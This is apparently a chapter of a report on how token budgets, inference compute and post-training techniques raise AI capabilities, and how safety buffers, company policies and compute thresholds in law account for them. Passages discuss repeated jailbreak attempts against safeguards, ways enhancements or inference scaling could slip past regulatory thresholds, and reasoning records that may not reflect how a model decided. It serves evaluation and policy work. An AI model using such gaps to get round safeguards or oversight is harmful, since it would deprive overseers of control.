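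Cost is the other point of disagreement. An impressive result that takes a model a billion tokens would matter less if hiring a person were cheaper. At Redwood's example rate, each doubling of task length multiplies the model's cost by eight and the person's by two, so a model that starts at a sixteenth of the person's price would cost the same after two doublings. METR's proposed "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a model and a person would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder describes the early results, from a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, as underwhelming, though newer models may do better.

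For the cybersecurity tasks, however, large token budgets cost little. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, far less than an expert would charge for a day's work. Prices also fall. If the cost of a given capability drops by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a budget 20 times too expensive today becomes affordable within two years. Evaluations of open models have to allow for falling prices because the models stay available after release.

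A direct test of the dispute would apply every technique now known to a model from a year or two ago and compare the result with current models. In the AISI experiment, which was a partial version of this test, Opus 4 and GPT-5 had the same scaffold and budgets as their successors and still did worse on most benchmarks, so extra inference compute alone did not close the gap. Measuring how much post-training could add would require training the old models further.

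### Reporting a curve instead of a score

A capability curve shows the score at every budget up to the largest one tested. If the curve is flat at the end, more tokens would probably add little with that set-up. If it is still rising, the final score understates what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting such curves, stating the rules for submissions and feedback, and comparing generations of models over the same wide range of budgets. In his conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown also proposed curves of performance against compute, and called for developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

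The whole curve is useful. Its upper end shows what a well-funded group could achieve, and its lower end shows what almost anyone could.

To check for a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the score rose over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

Improvement was measured as the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. A gain below 1 counted as a plateau, which means a rise of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling of tokens. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the shorter cybersecurity tasks. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

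The threshold is strict enough for chance to affect the result. TerminalBench had 86 tasks with five attempts each, so two late successes among a model's 430 attempts under one condition are enough to count as continued improvement. On FrontierMath, with 60 attempts, one late success is enough. Checking reliably for a plateau therefore takes many tasks and repeated attempts, as well as a large budget.

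The set-up, rather than the model, may also cause a plateau. A time limit or a poor method of summarizing old text can stop scores from rising as the token budget grows, and using the same tokens differently might raise them again. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but at the largest budgets a further tenfold increase helped a single run less than it would have helped repeated sampling. An evaluator who extends only single runs could mistake this slowdown for the model's limit.

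Evaluators have several ways to choose a budget when a model's score keeps rising with the budget. In a July note on metrics, METR (2026) points out that the common practice of reporting the score at the plateau is not well defined in this case. Evaluators can instead fix a target score and report the least spending needed to reach it, but this gives no number for a model that never gets there. Irregular proposed the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for anything to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again when extra tokens mainly prolong attempts that will fail anyway.

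The token budget with the lowest cost per success can understate a model's capability. Suppose a run with a budget of 10 million tokens costs $4 and succeeds 20 percent of the time, while a run with 50 million costs $10 and succeeds 25 percent of the time. The larger budget doubles the cost per success from $20 to $40, but it reveals more of what the model can do. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether reach has stopped rising, and on ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs.

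The same token budget can also restrict one model more than another. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of designing the physical layout of circuits, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 out of 1 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. A model that uses many tokens on small circuits has fewer left for checking large ones.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

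*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, argues that a published score describes only one test configuration if it is reported without details such as the token budget, time limit and number of attempts per task. McFadyen and colleagues looked for these details in 61 sources, including benchmark papers, leaderboards and developers' reports, mostly from 2025 and 2026. They found no token budget in 42 of them, no time limit in 47 and no number of attempts in 34.

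System cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, varied widely in which evaluation limits they disclosed. For TerminalBench, Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro stated none of the limits that McFadyen and colleagues looked for. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the time limit, the single submission allowed and the five attempts per task, but no token budget. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview did give a budget of 1 million tokens per task, but stated no limits for SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 gave the limit of one submission for HealthBench, but no token budget.

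Some developers have begun to publish curves showing how scores change with reasoning effort. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 does this for FrontierCode Diamond, a hard programming test. Digital Applied (2026), a technology blog, reports that scores rose from about 11.5 percent at the lowest effort setting to 30.9 percent at the highest, while GPT-5.5 stayed at around 5 to 6 percent. Effort settings are only a partial substitute for token counts, because "high" can mean a different amount of compute for each model.

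OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card applies the idea to safeguards. It reports how often the model withstands every attempt to extract harmful help as the number of attempts grows. A single-attempt score can be very misleading, because a model that resists 99 percent of independent attempts would withstand 100 in a row only 37 percent of the time.

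## Safety margins and rules based on training compute

A test shows what a model can do with the techniques known at the time, but people may use the model for years and find better ones. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend a safety buffer. Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available. To leave room for later techniques, the developer then adds protective measures, such as restricting access, at a capability level below the one it considers dangerous.

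The compute-equivalent gain is one way to express the size of this buffer. Suppose that, with today's best techniques, models of a certain family become dangerous at training compute C. If later techniques could add a further gain of G, the developer has to start protective measures at C/G, which is a tenth of C when G = 10.

Developers rarely know C, but they can lower the pass mark on a test instead. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which in 2023 counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 percent of the time, and a threshold as reached if it passed half the tasks. Suppose the danger begins at a 50 percent success rate. A 10 percent pass mark then leaves room for a 160-fold gain if the log-odds of success rise by 1 for every tenfold increase in training compute, but only a 13-fold gain if they rise by 2.

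Repeated attempts can use up much of this margin immediately. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of independent attempts has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. An attacker can reach this higher success rate without any new technique if they can tell when an attempt has worked.

A large buffer also restricts models that would have been harmless. Davidson and colleagues think a smaller one might be enough if the developer monitors how customers use the model and can cut off risky uses. The developer can no longer do either once it publishes the model's parameters or someone steals them.

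### Converting a gain into time

If the training compute of leading models grows by a factor of g each year, a gain is worth log(CEG)/log(g) years of growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts g at 5 for the period since 2020. A tenfold gain is then worth log(10)/log(5), or about 1.4 years. The table gives the number of years for other gains and growth rates:

| Gain | 6× a year | 5× a year | 4× a year | 2.5× a year |
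|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

Epoch AI gives 4 to 6 as the 90 percent confidence interval for the growth rate. The last column uses the growth rate of the total computing power of newly sold AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole, but Epoch AI expects that the top laboratories may hold a much larger share of all chips within a few years. Their growth would then depend more closely on chip production. Training runs have also been getting longer, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027, though developers could compensate by using more chips. If growth slows, the same compute-equivalent gain will correspond to more years of growth in training compute.

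The conversion leaves out improvements in training methods. If these were equivalent to another threefold increase in compute every year, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year, and a tenfold gain would equal only ten months of growth. Any error in the estimated gain also carries over into the converted time. Minerva's estimated gain of 1.2 million on MATH converts to 8.7 years, which is no more believable than the original figure.

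### Do gains multiply when techniques are combined?

Multiplying the published lower bounds for chain of thought (9), Toolformer's tools (20) and a verifier (26) gives 4,680, or more than five years of compute growth. Davidson and colleagues doubt that gains combine this way, because a few techniques would then produce an extremely high total. They suspect diminishing returns when several techniques are combined on the same task, but few studies report results for techniques both separately and together. The highest gains in their survey come from combinations, such as WebGPT's browser with best-of-4 selection, but they have little confidence in those figures.

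Combining techniques most likely brings diminishing returns because they fix some of the same mistakes. Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 math problems, half of them because of arithmetic errors. A calculator would prevent most of those errors, including many that a verifier would have caught, so adding a verifier after the calculator helps less. Techniques can also interfere with each other, as when ordinary reinforcement learning made recursive self-aggregation less effective on most tests.

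Eli and Joel found one case where two gains seemed to multiply. On HotpotQA, they credited the ReAct scaffold with 9 points, LATS with 39, and the two together with 49. If score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, gains multiply when points add, and 49 is slightly more than the sum. They had expected LATS to replace ReAct. But LATS extends ReAct's loop of thoughts and actions, so this is hardly a test of two separate techniques. Converting points to compute also relies on the same 15-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that makes the gain of 400 for LATS so doubtful.

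### How fast do new techniques arrive?

The right buffer also depends on how much better techniques become while a model is in use. Eli and Joel tried to estimate this for SaferAI, which wanted to know how much more capable an open or stolen model could become. Their forecast, which they posted in March 2024, has five steps:

1. Collect gains for 19 techniques published between May 2020 and October 2023.
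2. Reduce each gain to a figure for an "average task". WebGPT's 20 on question answering became 8, for example, because the browser helps much less with other work.
3. Within each of five categories, multiply the gains but discount techniques that overlap. Chain of thought, with an average gain of 3, raised the total for prompting from 26 to only 45.
4. Sort the five category totals from largest to smallest and combine them as C₁ × C₂^M × C₃^(M²) × C₄^(M³) × C₅^(M⁴), with M = 0.6.
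5. Fit a line to the combined gain over time.

The line rose by about one order of magnitude a year. At that rate, a buffer of 10 lasts one year.

M determines how much each extra category adds, and Eli and Joel call their choice arbitrary. Their final category totals were 16 for tools, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds, 161 for choosing among answers and 169 for fine-tuning data. Multiplied together without a discount, these come to 860 million. The formula gives much smaller totals, but they depend heavily on M:

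| M | Combined gain by October 2023 | Growth per year | Buffer needed for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 4× | 16 |
| 0.45 | 5,700 | 6× | 40 |
| 0.6 | 45,000 | 10× | 100 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 40× | 1,600 |

Eli and Joel consider all four values of M defensible but warn readers not to take the result too seriously. Many of the inputs are quick guesses. Newer techniques also tend to use more inference compute, so part of the growth comes from that extra compute rather than better methods. On the other hand, the list leaves out techniques whose gain nobody could calculate. Eli and Joel expected these errors to roughly cancel but had no evidence that they do.

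The trend may also flatten for any one model. Eli and Joel think it would be practically impossible to enhance GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, enough to match GPT-4 at competitive programming. Researchers keep developing techniques for newer and larger models, which can hide that an older model has stopped improving. Davidson and colleagues suspect that majority voting and best-of-n selection are one-time gains, while tool use and agent scaffolds still had room to improve.

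Reasoning training appeared in September 2024, and the central estimate of its compute-equivalent gain is about 10, so it alone would have used up a tenfold safety margin. That gain fits the forecast of one order of magnitude a year, but a single technique can't confirm a trend. Reasoning training has also become expensive, so an outsider with a stolen model might be unable to repeat it at the scale the leading developers now use.

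### From math scores to dangerous capabilities

Even a reliable forecast for the average task would be of little use for predicting a particular danger. An agent looking for a software vulnerability gets quick feedback, as it would on a math problem, while work on a biological weapon depends on slow laboratory experiments. A tenfold gain on competition math could correspond to a larger gain in finding vulnerabilities and hardly any in weapons work.

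People can adapt a technique that works in one area for use in another. Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone could train a verifier on instructions for biological experiments, as Cobbe and colleagues trained one on math solutions. They also cite a system that connected a language model to robotic equipment for chemical synthesis. So a low gain from existing tools would be weak evidence that a purpose-built tool couldn't do better.

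Some enhancements require restricted resources that the people running the tests can't access, such as classified data on software flaws or government expertise in nuclear physics. Goemans and colleagues call the resulting improvements "asset gain". They suggest the effect could be large, citing Davidson and colleagues for gains of around 1,000 from specialized data. That figure probably refers to Minerva's estimated gain of 1,700 on MATH, which comes from a straight-line fit that Davidson and colleagues distrusted. The gain from using secret data to develop a weapon is unknown.

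A developer could test plain models of several sizes directly on tasks related to the danger, rather than going through mathematics. The developer could then use the slope of those scores to convert a buffer of 10 into a pass mark.

### Margins in company policy

Anthropic (2023) built an allowance for enhancements into the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy assigned models to AI Safety Levels, with stricter security and release conditions at each higher level. A model belonged in level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. A model also belonged there if it would meet either condition after post-training that used the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time and cost less than 1 percent of the model's total training cost.

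The 1 percent limit covered most of the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey. It would not have covered the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1, which took about 20 percent as much compute as pretraining. A fixed percentage also amounts to much more compute for larger training runs. One percent of a run of 10²⁶ operations is 10²⁴ operations, more than it took to train Chinchilla.

The 2023 policy also called for new tests whenever "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more arithmetic, had grown by a set multiple. With compute growing fivefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about ten months, or less if methods also improve. This rule doesn't require new tests when someone finds a better scaffold for a finished model, so it works best alongside tests at regular intervals.

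In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release under the level 2 standard if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stricter safeguards. This condition is a qualitative safety buffer. The third major version, from February 2026, moved away from defining in advance which safeguards each level needs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as updated in July, recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety whenever a model reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It publishes its reasoning in Risk Reports and aims to have outsiders review them.

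A safety argument can account for new techniques without waiting for a new rule. It also gives a developer more freedom to decide how much margin is enough, and Anthropic acknowledges that people may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI welcomes the added transparency but notes that it still relies largely on Anthropic's own reporting. Anthropic also no longer promises to meet its industry-wide recommendations unless competitors do the same, because it thinks a developer that paused alone could let the least careful companies set the pace of development.

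One of the new thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, still involves compute. Anthropic considers it crossed if the rate of progress doubles and AI plausibly caused much of that increase. In its example, compute and training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, or a factor of 81.

### Compute thresholds in law

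Governments have used training compute to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has proposed far lower limits in an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence until it can be done safely. The thresholds, in training operations, are:

| Rule | Threshold | Effect above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
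| US executive order (rescinded) | 10²⁶ | Reporting to the government |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, plus a revenue test | Transparency requirements |
| MIRI, monitored | 10²² | Declaration, approval and oversight |
| MIRI, post-training | 10²³ | Post-training prohibited |
| MIRI, strict | 10²⁴ | Training prohibited |

Under MIRI's rules, Chinchilla's training run, at 5.9 × 10²³ operations, would be monitored but not banned. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning alone would be six times the post-training limit. But the verifier that gave a small GPT-3 model a compute-equivalent gain of 26 would be exempt. Even for the largest GPT-3, training a verifier on the same number of marked solutions would take about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations, far below MIRI's lowest threshold.

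The EU's compute threshold creates a presumption, so falling below it doesn't guarantee an exemption. Ord points out that Article 51 of the Act lets the EU's AI Office designate a model because of its capabilities. The Code of Practice, which sets out the duties in detail, requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risks. According to Goemans and colleagues, it also requires them to keep monitoring a model after release. California's law doesn't give officials a comparable power to designate models by capability.

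In a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI explains why training compute is a weaker guide to capability than it was when the EU drafted its rule. Pretraining then made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Reasoning training can now improve a model far more per operation than pretraining, so adding the two together hides a large difference in their effects. Tools and scaffolds add no training compute, however much they improve performance.

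Some of the compute behind a model may also be left out of its total. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and current rules typically count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the compute. When a larger model generates training text for a smaller one, the EU counts the compute used to generate it, but the US order didn't.

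A training compute threshold can be useful for choosing which models to examine, even if it predicts their abilities poorly, and Epoch AI doesn't conclude that regulators should give up on thresholds. Developers know roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and it can be compared between companies. The most capable models will also probably continue to come from the training runs that use the most compute.

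A compute threshold can also include a safety margin. If experts thought that plain models would become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations, and that enhancements could add a gain of 10, the threshold would be 10²⁵. With a gain of 100 it would be 10²⁴, which would cover many more harmless models. The threshold would also need to be lowered from time to time as training methods improved.

### Can inference compute defeat a threshold?

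Ord first made this case in February 2025, in an essay published by Forethought. In his example, using 10,000 times the usual inference compute lifts a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, below the EU's threshold, to the level of one trained with 10²⁷, far above it. Someone with only a few important tasks could use an even larger multiple, because they wouldn't have to provide the extra compute to millions of other users. Ord concluded that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach of basing rules on training compute.

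Counting inference compute as well would be difficult because existing thresholds apply to a model, but the amount of inference depends on how people use it. A regulator can't know that when the developer finishes training. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. He accepts that this would make the rules more complicated and the boundary less clear.

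By October 2025, Ord no longer thought that inference scaling necessarily ruled out training-compute thresholds, though he still thought it complicated their use. Models trained with large amounts of compute also benefit from longer reasoning, so the strongest systems will probably still be above the thresholds. He advises regulators to test capabilities with large inference budgets instead of relying on training compute alone.

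Ruiloba Portilla replies that training compute still limits what inference can achieve. His main evidence is that scores plateau as models use more tokens. He wrote the analysis during a fellowship at MIRI, whose proposal depends on training compute thresholds, but he accepts that the thresholds should allow for gains from inference.

Ruiloba Portilla's reply depends on the plateau, because at the exchange rate he measured, the model in Ord's example would otherwise almost reach the 10²⁷ level. But the data don't cover drawing many samples and filtering them, the method that keeps improving longest when a program can check the results. The reply is therefore least secure for tasks that allow such checks, such as breaking into computers.

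DeepSeek-R1 is good evidence that a model below the EU's training compute threshold can perform like a leading model of its day. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster, that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, roughly a third of the threshold. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inference, because efficient training may explain much of R1's performance and OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute.

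Caparelli Piochi proposes three additions to the EU's Code of Practice. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. The first two are practical when a company runs the model itself, but they don't bind someone who downloads the parameters. A limit on each call also doesn't restrict an agent that makes hundreds of calls. The records are useful only if the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer, which researchers can't yet guarantee.

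The poster also warns that the inference compute of agents can far exceed the model's training compute. This can be true of all users' tasks combined, but not of an ordinary single task. A 50-million-token task on a model of Chinchilla's size takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/80,000 of Chinchilla's training compute.

Ord's other argument is about inference compute used during training. A developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to give equally good answers without that reasoning, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. After 40 days it reached an estimated rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, compared with about 3,700 for the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol. Without search it still scored 3,055, the level of a professional player.

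If this worked for language models, a company could make its internal models much more capable without the public knowing. The compute would count towards the EU's threshold, but Ord notes that the duties begin only when a developer puts the model on the EU market. He also admits that the process might level off quickly, or work only in fields where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics.

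Ruiloba Portilla finds this argument harder to dismiss. Developers are building models that are cheap to run, and he estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index falls about 73-fold a year, though other reasonable calculations put the figure anywhere from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Falling costs make it easier to generate long reasoning for training, but it's unclear from public data whether any company has repeated the cycle of generating reasoning and training on it enough times to matter.

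### Rules for products, companies, agents and clouds

Goemans and colleagues want to keep rules for models but add other rules, because a growing share of capability comes from what people do with a model after its release. Nine of the paper's 11 authors work at Google DeepMind. The company would have to follow many of these rules, but some of its responsibility could also move to other companies.

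Developers could start by changing how they test models. Since nobody can find the most a model could ever do, they could estimate what someone with given resources could get it to do in a given time. They could then watch leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new techniques and retest the model when a promising one appears. If the model's parameters are public, retesting might reveal a danger that the developer can no longer remove.

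Some rules would apply to companies that build products on other developers' models. If a coding assistant is much more capable than the model inside it, its maker is in the best position to test it and add safeguards. But there are a very large number of such products, and regulators would have to find the few that extend what AI can do.

Regulating a developer as a whole avoids having to sort its models and products. Regulators could require a company to review any new scaffold, or any large increase in reasoning budget, before release. Goemans and colleagues see three weaknesses in this approach: it doesn't cover open models that anyone can modify, licensing requirements could protect established companies from competition, and internal reviews may become a formality.

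They suggest limiting what each agent may access, giving each one an identifier that shows who is responsible for it, and testing how groups of agents behave together. These measures would help with accidents among law-abiding users, but a criminal running an agent on private hardware would have little reason to give it an identifier.

Cloud companies could verify their customers, scan for dangerous content or look for unusual spikes in inference compute. Goemans and colleagues think combining these methods is most promising, for example by flagging a spike that coincides with a content warning, unless a verified customer has a legitimate explanation. Privacy law and the cost of scanning are serious obstacles. The spikes may also be too small to notice, since the UK AI Security Institute's long cybersecurity runs cost only about $10 each on average.

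Critics object that the underlying model still determines what a scaffold or a larger budget can achieve, and that most of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues answer that weaker models can become dangerous in more people's hands even if the best systems remain the most capable. Critics also complain that many of the proposals aren't ready. Goemans and colleagues reply that waiting for model-based rules to fail would leave governments unprepared.

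They also recommend defenses that work however an attacker obtained the capability. US policy, for example, calls for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Screening can stop a dangerous order whether the buyer used a large model, a small one with a good scaffold or no AI at all. However, it protects only against attacks that need material from a supplier that screens.
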